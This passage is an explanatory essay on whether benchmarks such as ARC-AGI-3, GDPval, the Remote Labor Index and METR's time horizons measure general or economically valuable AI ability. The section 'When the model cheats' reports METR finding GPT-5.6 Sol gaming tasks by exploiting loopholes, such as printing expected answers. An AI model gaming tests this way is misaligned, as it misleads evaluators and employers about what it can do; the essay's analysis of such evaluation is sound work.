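Ning says this pattern fits training on that genre of game, though his test cannot show what data Anthropic used. The pattern also exposes a gap between the ARC-AGI-3 score, which counts only actions inside the game, and Chollet's definition, which divides by priors and all relevant experience. If two systems took the same number of actions on the test, they would get the same score even if one had practised on a million similar games and the other had never seen a game. Keeping the test games private prevents systems from memorising them, but systems can still practise on other games of the same genre.

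### Which score describes the system?

The case for the adapter begins with OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which criticizes the standard harness for discarding GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action. The model could see a record of its moves and some short notes, but not the reasoning behind them. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest parts.

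OpenAI changed two settings, keeping the reasoning from one action to the next and summarising old material instead of deleting it. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI argues that these settings match how it trains its models and how customers use them, so the standard harness tests Sol under conditions it was not built for.

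Chollet largely accepted this. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes him distinguishing harnesses built for the benchmark, which he rules out, from general settings available to every customer, which he allows. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies makes comparisons less equal, but thought this acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost.

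Good evidence supports his distinction. Researchers at Duke University wrote a harness by hand for Opus 4.6, and the model scored 97.1% on a game the harness was designed for but 0% on an unfamiliar one, because the knowledge was in the researchers' software. A harness can also be specialised without containing the answers to particular games. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program and test it against what happened. Their 99% is a self-reported result on the public games, and they reran low-scoring games with a second model and kept the better score. The result shows how much a good method of investigation can add, but people supplied the method.

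For GPT-6 Astra, the same choice of settings changed the score by 37 points. ARC Prize defends the 62.7% score as a comparison between companies under identical conditions, and believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The standard harness provides all the information needed to solve each game but leaves the model to decide what to write down, which requires the useful ability to judge what will matter later.

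TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* argues more strongly against the adapter. With its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% in the adapter, 34 points more than with maximum reasoning in the standard harness. TNW takes this to mean that the software mattered more than the reasoning. It also criticises the popular comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which appeared in its own coverage too, because the two scores come from different harnesses.

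That criticism of the comparison is right, but the headline overstates it by claiming the number came "from a harness, not the model". The adapter contains no rules or strategies for the games. It preserves Astra's own reasoning, and a weak model would gain little from remembering bad ideas. The human testers had no notepads or code, but they could remember their thinking from one move to the next, so the adapter brings the test closer to the conditions under which people played.

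The standard harness also affects scores unevenly. With no reasoning effort, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 35.2% in it, twice the 17.5% it scored at low effort. This may be because a model with no private reasoning puts more of its thinking into the notes, which the harness keeps. The choice of harness changes which company's model ranks higher. Fable 5.2 beats Astra by 11 points in the standard harness but trails it by 2 in the adapter. Testing every model in the same harness can still favour one that writes better notes.

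The 99.9% score is the better measure of whether Astra can learn these games as customers would use it, but 62.7% is better for comparing it with Opus 5 or tracking progress since March, because the earlier scores come from the same harness. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now labels the two conditions separately, which is more informative than reporting only one. ARC Prize also tested Astra with a sandbox for running code, where it built its own maze solver for one game. Those results reflect the model and its tools together, and no human tester had similar tools.

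### After a perfect score

At its maximum reasoning effort in the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average, so it did not win by brute force. ARC Prize had expected AI to remain less efficient than people even after it could finish the games, but found that once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do.

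"Efficient" here refers only to the number of actions a system takes. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 in computing, whereas ARC Prize paid people about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses. A system that needs little experience but a lot of computation may still be too expensive for many jobs.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, says that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, meaning that it leaves almost no room for a higher score. ARC Prize agrees but, unlike some others, does not claim that Astra is AGI. It had previously said that saturating the test would not prove that a system is AGI.

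One reason is the narrow range of the games, which are played on a grid of coloured squares. Each has fixed rules, a definite goal and an outcome that follows exactly from the player's actions. A nurse starting on a new ward has to do things the games don't require, such as learning from colleagues who disagree, coping with chance events and deciding which of several goals matters most.

The other reason is how ARC Prize chooses its tests. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can, and it looks for tasks that people find easy and current AI finds hard. Failing such a task is strong evidence that an AI falls short of the definition, but mastering it doesn't show whether the AI can learn the tasks it hasn't been tested on.

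Entries in the 2026 competition, which had to run offline, scored lower than the leading commercial models. The best entry on ARC-AGI-3, from Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%. Faisal reports that the $700,000 grand prize for that test remained unclaimed.

ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. It will cover what the organisers call the "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas rather than known ones. These tasks will be harder to score than games, where anyone can count the moves a player takes to reach the goal. There is no such count for a new idea, and judges may disagree about whether it is new.

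## Testing whether a system can do people's work

ARC-AGI-3 tests how quickly a system learns a game, but under OpenAI's charter, an AGI must outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". To test whether a system meets that definition, an assessor would need a list of occupations, a value for each task, a standard of quality, and evidence that the system can do a whole job, not just parts of it.

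The choice of weights alone can decide the result. An economy might have 60 care workers who earn $20,000 a year, 30 clerks who earn $40,000 and 10 lawyers who earn $150,000. A system that outperforms the clerks and lawyers but cannot do care work would cover two of the three occupations and 69% of the wage bill, but only 40% of the workers. If the pay of clerks and lawyers then fell by 60% because AI could do their work, the same system would cover only 47% of the wage bill and would no longer qualify as AGI by that measure, even though it had not changed. An assessor would therefore have to use wages from a fixed date.

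### GDPval

OpenAI released its own test of paid work, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), in September 2025. *GDPval* covers the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product, and selects the mainly digital occupations with the largest total pay within each sector. Workers in the 44 selected occupations earn about $3 trillion a year in total. An occupation counted as digital if GPT-4o classified at least 60% of its tasks as digital.

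This filter makes the test practical, because a model can only submit files. But it also means a perfect score would not satisfy the charter, which does not exclude manual work. The wage data used for the list cover 831 occupations.

Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the 1,320 tasks, basing them on their own work. Each task consists of a request, usually with reference files, and a finished product such as a spreadsheet or set of slides. The median task takes a professional four hours. Patwardhan and colleagues value each task by multiplying the estimated time by the median hourly wage in that occupation. The median value is $147, and the highest is about $32,000.

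The main results come from a subset of 220 tasks, five per occupation. Graders from the same occupation compared unlabelled work by people and models, and a typical comparison took them over an hour. Human graders agreed with each other 71% of the time. They could sometimes guess which work came from a model, because OpenAI's models often used long dashes and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

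Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with 47.6% of its work judged at least as good as the professional's. GPT-5 had a win rate of 39.0%. Human level on this scale is nearer 50% than 100%, because two equally good professionals would each win half their comparisons if graders never declared a tie.

Scores have risen a lot since then. *LLM Benchmark Watch*, a page that collects published results, lists a score of 84.9% for OpenAI's later GPT-5.5. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed that GPT-6 Astra does the most demanding professional work with unmatched speed, accuracy and judgement, but a developer's description of its own product is much weaker evidence than a blind comparison. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, includes its own version of GDPval among the ten tests in the index it uses to rank Astra.

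A model can win fairly often and still save little time, because someone has to check its work. On average, a professional needed 404 minutes to do one of the 220 tasks, and an expert needed 109 minutes to assess a model's attempt. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes, which is 90 times faster than a person. But suppose an expert reviews every attempt and redoes the 61% that fall short. The average time is then:

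4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

This is only 1.12 times faster than doing the task without AI. The comparison slightly understates the benefit of using the model, because it leaves out the time a manager would spend checking a person's work. It also leaves out the consequences of serious mistakes. Other experts examined the tasks GPT-5 had lost and rated about 3% of its failures as catastrophic, a category that includes giving a wrong diagnosis and recommending fraud.

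### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) took its tasks from an actual market. The team, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, recruited 358 freelancers through the online marketplace Upwork and paid an average of $41 for each sample of past work. They collected 550 projects this way, added some from elsewhere, and kept 240 after checking that each had a usable brief, the necessary input files and a finished product made by a professional.

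The projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work, including architecture, animation, game development, audio production and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. Mazeika and colleagues keep 230 of the projects private.

Three evaluators judge each AI submission, and the majority decides. To pass, the work must satisfy the brief as well as the freelancer's did and be good enough for "a reasonable client" to accept. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

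In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or about six projects, compared with 1.7%, or about four, for GPT-5. That difference is too small to rank the agents with any confidence. The evaluators found poor quality in 46% of submissions and missing pieces in 36%. In one typical failure, the agent submitted an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes.

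Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, compared with 71% for GDPval, but high agreement is easy to reach when nearly every project fails. Two evaluators who each passed 3% of projects at random would also agree about 94% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as submissions get more complex. They also describe an audit of every submission marked as a success, which is better protection against false passes than the agreement figure.

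The index can also weight projects by price, which changes the results. Manus completed 2.5% of the projects but earned only $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%, because it succeeded mostly on cheaper ones. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the same automation rate, 2.1%, but Sonnet earned $1,280 and Grok $858. An assessor applying the charter's criterion of "valuable" work would report the dollar figures first.

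Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 464* that the top automation rate had reached 16.1% by July 2026. The Decoder attributes that score to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and gives 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Developers have since released stronger models, so the best systems of late 2026 would probably score higher.

### How one model can score 85% and 6%

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
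|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Professionals wrote them, based on their work | Mostly finished projects from freelancers |
| Number | 1,320, with 220 in the main results | 240 |
| Median human time | 4 hours | 11.5 hours |
| Graders | Members of the same occupation | Trained evaluators and subject experts |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 6.3% |

Much of the gap comes from the kind of work each benchmark tests. GDPval's tasks mostly lead to documents, spreadsheets and slides, which models can write or produce with code. Many Remote Labor Index projects require the agent to look at a building or listen to a recording, notice what is wrong, and fix it. Mazeika and colleagues found that agents often failed because they could not check their own work in this way. Agents succeeded more often at writing reports, making logos and coding interactive charts.

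Length also matters, because a client judges a project as a whole. If a model does each of ten independent parts acceptably 85% of the time, the whole project is acceptable only about 20% of the time. A model could therefore score high on single documents and low on projects without any special weakness at projects.

GDPval also differs from ordinary work in its detailed requests, which specify where to find the data, how to approach the problem and what the product should look like. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their original length on average, GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it had trouble working out the missing context.

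The two scores don't contradict each other, but neither measures "most economically valuable work". GDPval is closer to what salaried office workers do, and the Remote Labor Index is closer to what freelancers sell online. An assessor would think GPT-5.5 was better than most professionals if they had only the GDPval score, and nearly useless if they had only the Remote Labor Index score.

### METR's time horizon

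METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, reports the length of task a system can complete instead of the share of tasks. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, set out the method:

1. Collect tasks of very different lengths. Their 170 tasks range from picking out a certain type of file from a list of four, which takes a person three seconds, to speeding up a financial program, which takes eight hours or so. A few tasks are longer.
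2. Pay skilled people to do the tasks, and time them. They know the field but have not seen the particular project before. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the length is two hours.
3. Have the AI agent attempt each task about eight times, and mark each attempt as a success or a failure.
4. Fit a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the logarithm of task length.
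5. Read off the length at which the curve crosses 50%, which is the agent's 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

The curve has the same S shape as in item response theory:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and β is the slope, which shows how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This scale bases a task's difficulty on how long it takes people, so its unit is time, which people understand. The Epoch Capabilities Index instead bases difficulty on how well AI systems do on the task.

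Suppose an agent succeeds in 65% of attempts at one-hour tasks and 35% of attempts at four-hour tasks. With only these two results, we can fit the curve by hand.

1. Convert the success rates to log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. For one-hour tasks, this is ln(0.65/0.35) = 0.62. For four-hour tasks, it is −0.62.
2. Going from one hour to four doubles the length twice, and the log-odds fall by 1.24. They therefore fall by 0.62 for each doubling.
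3. A 50% chance of success has log-odds of 0, which is one doubling above one hour. The 50% horizon is two hours.
4. An 80% chance has log-odds of ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. This is 1.39 / 0.62 = 2.24 doublings below two hours, so the 80% horizon is about 25 minutes.

The 50% horizon in this example is almost five times as long as the 80% horizon, and Kwa and colleagues found that it was four to six times as long for real agents. On the same curve, the horizon for a 95% chance of success is about four minutes, though Kwa and colleagues do not think their data can support estimates at such high success rates.

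A two-hour horizon is measured in human working time, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains. An agent might do a two-hour task in five minutes or in five hours. People often misread the horizon as the time an agent can work unattended.

Kwa and colleagues estimated a 50% horizon of two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, and 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in 2025. Over that period, the horizon doubled about every seven months. The 80% horizon grew at almost the same rate.

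### What the hours are worth

METR has since moved to a new suite, Time Horizon 1.1. When METR (2026) used it to re-estimate the time horizons of 14 models, most of the new values fell within the uncertainty of the old ones. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the new suite's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They note that METR had no valid human timing for 29% of the tasks, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate of the task's length instead.

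They also tested the assumption that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. This was roughly true of most lengths, but tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI. A small improvement can therefore raise an agent's horizon from 3 minutes to 30, whereas going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, also a factor of ten, takes a much larger improvement. This changes the estimates for older models most, because several of them had horizons between 2 and 15 minutes.

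Current models pose a different problem because their horizons are near the upper limit of what the tasks can measure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, measured in 2026. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable because few of its tasks are that long. At one doubling every seven months, o3's 110 minutes would have grown to about six hours after a year, so even the 16-hour lower bound suggests progress has been faster than the original trend.

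When a model succeeds at most of the tasks, its 50% point lies beyond most of the data, and small changes in its results shift the estimated horizon a lot. An agent with the slope from the worked example and an 80% success rate on eight-hour tasks would have a horizon of about 38 hours. At a 75% success rate the horizon would be 27 hours, and at 85% it would be 56 hours. The current suite goes up to only about 30 hours, so it would provide little evidence at those lengths for checking the estimate.

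In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian described METR's chart as ending with Mythos in May. METR also tested a later model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but did not get a usable figure.

### When the model cheats

In its June evaluation, METR (2026) detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness. An agent cheats when it breaks a task's rules or exploits a loophole. For example, an agent asked to make a program faster could find the file with the expected answers and write a program that prints them.

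METR's usual rule is to count such attempts as failures. R&D World reports the result under that rule and two others:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Sol's 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours (interval from 13 to 11,400) |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours |

The interval around the 71-hour figure extends to more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

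The rule for scoring cheating can greatly affect the result. Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at a long task, with four honest successes, two honest failures and four cheating attempts. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 67% if the assessor excludes those attempts, and 80% if cheating counts as success. At 40%, the task is beyond the agent's 50% horizon, while at 67% or 80% it is within it. Because there are few long tasks, a handful of changes like this can move the whole curve.

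Leaving out the cheating attempts probably biases the result. An agent has more reason to cheat on a task it can't do honestly, so the remaining attempts may make the agent look better than it is. The exclusion also discards data from some of the most informative tasks, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out.

Counting cheating as failure makes most sense for an employer, who would not accept the work. But it may underestimate what the model can do, because some of those attempts might have succeeded without cheating. If METR closed every loophole and ran the tests again, each of those attempts would either succeed honestly or fail. The result should then lie between the lowest figure, 11.3 hours, and the highest, which is more than 270 hours. The cheating is also evidence of how Sol tends to behave, and an employer might reasonably care more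 about that than about where in this range its capability lies.

### From tasks to jobs

Critics object that an agent is not doing a job if it succeeds only half the time on tasks that someone else has carefully specified. Even with an 80% chance of completing each task, it would finish a project of five independent tasks only about a third of the time.

At its 50% horizon, an agent can reliably do some tasks and reliably fails at others of the same length, rather than having an even chance at each. Nguyen and Fithian found that when an AI attempted the same task several times, 83% of the sets of attempts were all successes or all failures, whereas about 60% would have been if repeated attempts were independent. An employer who learns which tasks the agent can do can get good work from it, but one who responds to a failure by telling it to try again will often get another failure.

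The objection about specification is harder to answer. METR scores its tasks automatically, so each one has a definite right answer or target, which real work often lacks. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 features that make work messy, such as a changing environment, and found that agents did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length.

METR also gave people and agents some real problems from its own software. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers, and the agents' success rates matched those predicted from the contractors' times. At that ratio, a task at the limit of an agent's two-hour horizon might take an experienced employee 7 to 24 minutes. These shorter times are the right ones for comparing an agent with a member of staff.

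These time horizons also don't carry over easily to other occupations. METR concentrates on software and research partly because it wants to know when AI could speed up AI research. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other fields, including self-driving and computer use. According to Nguyen and Fithian's description of the results, the time a person needed to answer questions about videos was a weak predictor of whether an AI would succeed. They cite a similar finding by Mertens and colleagues for a broad range of economically useful tasks. If human time doesn't predict success, an assessor can still compare models on those tasks but can't give the models a meaningful time horizon.

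Defenders of the measure reply that the trend can be informative even if the estimated hours are wrong. Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the rate of growth than in any single model's horizon, because an unusually easy set of tasks raises every model's estimate together. The rate was also similar for messier and tidier tasks. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) criticises the reliance on automatic scoring but takes the clear trend as a sign that METR is measuring something real.

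The reply has some merit, because a constant error only delays the date at which a system reaches a given level. If the true horizon on ordinary office work is a tenth as long as on METR's tasks, office work would lag by about 3.3 doublings. That is about 23 months if the horizon doubles every seven months, or 13 months if it doubles every four.

This argument assumes that the gap stays the same size, though, and evidence for that has to come from messier work. The Remote Labor Index provides some, since its top score rose from 2.5% to 16.1% in about nine months on projects that aren't scored automatically. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) also finds broad and continuous improvement, based on over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers, covering more than 6,000 text-based tasks. These results show that progress isn't confined to tasks a computer can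 mark, but they don't establish that it is equally fast on all tasks.

There is still no test of a whole job. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect AI systems that score higher on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index to be more useful in practice, but think the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to show that AI could take over a profession. GDPval leaves out work that depends on unwritten knowledge or on talking to other people, and the Remote Labor Index leaves out projects that require teamwork or contact with the client. In many jobs, most of the difficulty comes from the kinds of work these benchmarks leave out. A bookkeeper may finish a spreadsheet in an hour but need a week of messages to find out why a supplier sent two different invoices.

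A more direct test would put the system in a vacant post for a month or more, with the same access, colleagues and manager as a new employee. Kwa and colleagues chose one month, or 167 working hours, as a milestone partly because new employees often start to be useful around then. Hong's trial of models on Epoch AI's own work is a small step towards such a test, though it used separate tasks rather than a continuous job.

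Trials like this would be slow and hard to compare. No two jobs are the same, and a manager can't rerun the month eight times to measure how much the results vary. Ten trials in each of GDPval's 44 occupations would require 440 vacancies and would still leave out nearly all manual work. The model might also be out of date before the trials ended, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about two months after GPT-6 Astra.

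## Whether the tests measure general ability

GPT-5.5's high score on GDPval would have been a poor guide to its results on the Remote Labor Index. Psychologists have long faced a similar problem, because they can only infer people's abilities from their test answers. They have worked out what evidence is needed to treat a score as a measure of ability, and AI researchers have begun to borrow their methods.

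### Reliability, validity and invariance

A test's reliability is the share of the variance in its scores (the square of their standard deviation) that comes from real differences between test-takers rather than chance. Suppose chance variation in models' scores on a coding test has a standard deviation of 5 points, and the true scores of a mixed group of old and new models have a standard deviation of 10. The reliability is then 100/(100 + 25), or 0.8. If a company uses the same test to choose between a few leading models whose true scores have a standard deviation of only 3, the reliability falls to 9/(9 + 25), or about 0.26, which means that most of the variance in those models' scores comes from chance.

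A consistent score can still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the intended ability. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) describes several kinds of evidence for it. The questions should cover the task fairly, and the test-takers should not have seen them before (content validity). Two independent tests of the same task should give similar results (concurrent validity). Scores should correlate with scores for related abilities (convergent validity) and much less with scores for unrelated ones (discriminant validity).

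*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) gives an example of poor discriminant validity. If models' scores on one mathematics benchmark correlate no better with their scores on another mathematics benchmark than with their scores on a history quiz, the scores are not evidence of a distinct mathematical ability, and both benchmarks may only measure how well models do on benchmarks in general.

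Predictive validity is how well a score predicts something outside the test. *Defining intelligence* (Gignac and Szodorai, 2024) reports that general intelligence in people predicts school results, occupation, income and length of life. To check the predictive validity of an AI model's bar exam score, a law firm might test whether it predicts how many of the model's draft contracts the partners would sign without changes.

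Measurement invariance means that equal scores indicate equal ability in different groups. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) defines it formally. If x is a test score, w is the ability, and v is any other characteristic of the test-taker, such as being a person or a machine, then a test is invariant when:

F(x | w, v) = F(x | w)

A test measures ability in the same way for people and models if, once an assessor knows a test-taker's ability, knowing the group doesn't improve a prediction of the score. Suppose people with ability w score 50 + 10w on average on a set of word problems, while models with the same ability score 70 + 5w because their developers trained them on similar problems. A score of 70 then indicates an ability of 2 in a person and 0 in a model. A score of 90 indicates an ability of 4 in both, so an assessor could not correct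 the comparison by subtracting a fixed number of points from every model's score.

### The sceptic's argument

A sceptic about readiness scores can argue as follows:

1. A score is meaningful only if it reflects the ability it is supposed to measure.
2. In people, the step from test questions to general ability rests on correlations and predictions that psychologists established by testing people.
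3. Those correlations and predictions need not hold for machines whose developers trained them on material like the tests.
4. Equal scores therefore need not mean equal ability.

The reasoning is valid, but equal scores could still mean equal ability on some tests. Most of the dispute is therefore about how often and how badly the patterns seen in humans fail to hold in machines.

Few people would dispute that a score must reflect the intended ability, but people disagree about what this requires. Freiesleben compares three accounts. Borsboom requires that the ability exist in the test-taker and cause the score. Messick and Kane require evidence that justifies a particular interpretation and use of the score. Cronbach and Meehl argued in 1955 that an ability gets its meaning from its place in a "nomological network", a web of expected relationships with other abilities and with observable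 behaviour.

Borsboom's account sets the hardest standard for AI. Researchers who study the internal workings of models have found mechanisms for narrow tasks and concepts, such as addition or a particular landmark, but nothing that clearly corresponds to reasoning. Freiesleben prefers the network account, partly because it suits machines. Researchers can easily run one model on hundreds of tasks, whereas psychologists can rarely give the same people dozens of long tests.

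### How practice breaks the link in people

There is good evidence that whether we can infer an ability from a test score depends on who took the test. The typical adult can repeat about seven digits after hearing them once. Gignac and Szodorai describe two students who reached 68 and 82 digits after about 250 hours of practice, and the one who reached 68 later reached 106. A psychologist who knew only these scores would think both had exceptional memories. But in another study, people who trained on digits did not get better at remembering letters, so digit span is a useful sign of memory only in people who haven't practised it.

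Smaller amounts of practice also raise scores. Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices is a set of 36 visual puzzles that psychologists regard as one of the best tests of reasoning. One group of people who took it three times, about 45 days apart, answered roughly two more questions correctly on each retake. Later studies attributed such gains to familiarity with the format and better test-taking strategies rather than improved reasoning.

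Publishers of intelligence tests restrict access to the questions so that people can't practise on them. AI developers, however, have often trained their systems on similar questions. Gignac and Szodorai cite a review of systems that solve Raven's-style puzzles after training on puzzles of the same type. The review noted that the 60 puzzles in the standard version were too few for training. Psychologists would not accept the score of a person who had prepared this way.

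Tests for people also leave out abilities that nearly every candidate has. A medical licensing exam doesn't check whether candidates can remember a patient they met yesterday, because they all can. Examiners can safely assume that a person who passes has these abilities, but not that a model with the same mark does.

### Do the human patterns appear in models?

The clearest failures of invariance come from personality questionnaires. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) summarises an experiment in which three language models took a standard questionnaire on five personality traits. The models often agreed with both a statement and its opposite, which distorted their answers by up to 1.5 scale points. Their answers did not group into the five traits as people's do. A common statistic for internal consistency was still acceptable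 in some cases, so a researcher who checked only that statistic would have missed the problem.

The experiment is limited evidence about tests of ability, because an arithmetic question has a right answer that a model can't reach by being agreeable. It shows that the human pattern can disappear, but each ability test has to be checked separately.

A human-like pattern of answers is not enough to establish validity either. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Psychometrics*, gave four older models a consumer survey about Amazon's product recommendations. The questions covered how useful and easy to use the recommendations were, and whether the respondent intended to buy from Amazon again. Li and colleagues report that the answers generally met their criteria for convergent, discriminant, predictive and external validity. But the models have never bought anything, so they cannot have a shopper's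 intentions. They had learned from text how people's answers to such questions correlate. To get enough variety for the statistics, the researchers also had to start each survey with a random answer to a random question and have the model answer the rest.

Correlations between survey answers are therefore weaker evidence about a model than about a person. Imitation is less of a concern when testing ability, because a model that can solve new problems by imitating a good mathematician has still solved them.

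### Four thousand models and nineteen tasks

Kearns ran a much larger test of whether benchmark scores reveal distinct abilities, using 4,395 openly available models and 19 sets of multiple-choice questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of language and logic tasks. Scores on two tasks that both involve looking up attributes in structured lists correlated at 0.93, while scores on a task about sports and a puzzle about who is lying correlated at only 0.11. This is roughly what convergent and discriminant validity require.

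Kearns then compared several statistical models of the scores. In the simplest, a form of the factor analysis that psychologists use, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks had in common. AI models with more parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) tended to score higher on this factor, and Kearns concluded that it was a stand-in for size. The thesis proposes a "structured capabilities model" in which scores rise with ability along an S-shaped curve, as in item response theory, and size influences the abilities. This model had three main factors instead of one dominant factor, and they accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%.

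The results only partly support the conclusion about size. Using the S-shape alone, without size, gave almost the same three factors, at 41%, 37% and 14%. The dominant factor may therefore be due in large part to fitting straight lines to curved data. Size also explained less than half of the variation in that factor. When Kearns removed the effect of size from every task's scores, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so models that do well for their size on one task still tend to do so on others.

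That correlation does not establish a general ability, because models of the same size can differ greatly in the amount and quality of their training. Many models on the leaderboard are also closely related. In an earlier study of the leaderboard's models, Ilić and Gignac cut 3,862 entries to 591 to remove redundant ones, whereas Kearns dropped only those with missing results.

Kearns also tested how well the method predicts stronger models' scores. For each of the 19 tasks, the method estimated models' abilities from the other 18, learned how those abilities related to the weaker models' scores on the remaining task, and predicted the scores of the top fifth of models. Its mean squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for a rival method and 3.56 for predictions from model size alone. The difference between the two methods was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of it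 came from a single task. The much larger improvement over size alone suggests that scores on some tests help predict performance on others. However, all 19 tasks are multiple-choice, so the experiment provides little evidence about performance in other formats.

Reddy (2025), in *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation*, makes the stronger claim that human theories of intelligence cannot apply to language models at all, but the methods are too flawed to support it. Under the printed instructions for the AI grader, correct and incorrect answers both score 1.0. The abstract reports accuracy both near zero and at 100% on the same knowledge questions. Reddy converts scores into IQs without giving the human averages that the formula needs, and the list of nine models includes one twice.

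Reddy also calculates that eight models would almost never all get perfect scores on 50 questions by chance. This is true if the models guess at random, but models that know the answers should all get perfect scores. None of the paper's figures are reliable evidence about AI.

### Intelligence or achievement

Gignac and Szodorai accept that AI systems do well on tests but dispute whether to call this intelligence. They define artificial intelligence as a system's maximal capacity to complete a new, standardised, objectively scored task using computational algorithms. Achievement is what someone attains in a particular field through instruction or practice, and expertise is a very high level of achievement. A law graduate who passes the bar exam after months of study has shown achievement. They conclude that AI systems have mostly shown achievement and expertise, because developers often train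 them on material like the tests.

They give the example of a program that solved the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. People who take the puzzle as a test have to work out a strategy themselves, but the program's designers had supplied procedures for organising and solving such problems, so they had done some of the thinking. Chollet makes a similar point in *On the Measure of Intelligence* about a program from the 1960s that solved visual analogies. A programmer who has seen an intelligence test can work out its abstract structure and write the solution into the software.

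The distinction is useful but less sharp than it looks. Gignac and Szodorai give the meaning of the word "ambiguous" as an example of a well-scored question, but people can answer it only if they have learned the word. Chollet is more consistent, because he would leave acquired knowledge out of AI tests altogether. It is also hard to tell what is new to a model trained on much of the public internet. A puzzle may have new pictures but a familiar rule, or a new rule that combines two familiar ones.

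Gignac and Szodorai's 2024 verdict needs updating. The leading models' recent results on ARC-AGI-3's private games are better evidence of intelligence, as the two researchers define it, than any exam result, although practice on similar games may have helped the models.

A test of achievement is enough for some decisions. A firm that wants software to file routine tax returns does not need it to solve new problems. The distinction between achievement and general ability matters much more when people infer from a score that a system could handle work unlike anything in its training, as they usually do when making claims about AGI.

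### Strange intelligence

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, by the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), rejects the common assumption that AI progresses along a single line from narrow programs, through human-level general intelligence, to superintelligence. The paper defines intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and treats it as more general when the range of goals and environments is broader. There are a huge number of both, with no natural way to divide them up or decide how much each should count. Two equally reasonable formulas might therefore give the same system very different scores for general intelligence.

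People's abilities are uneven too, so using people as the standard doesn't solve the problem. People learn languages easily but struggle with abstract logic, and their working memories are very small compared with a computer's. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call intelligence "familiar" to the degree that it resembles our own. They expect AI to remain "strange", with superhuman abilities alongside errors that hardly any person would make. Such a system might never go through a stage where its abilities match a person's.

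Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that a program that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle may still be intelligent, since people fall for optical illusions and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. Their argument also implies that a high score on an IQ test doesn't show that a program has broad ability, because the evidence linking IQ scores to other abilities comes only from studies of humans.

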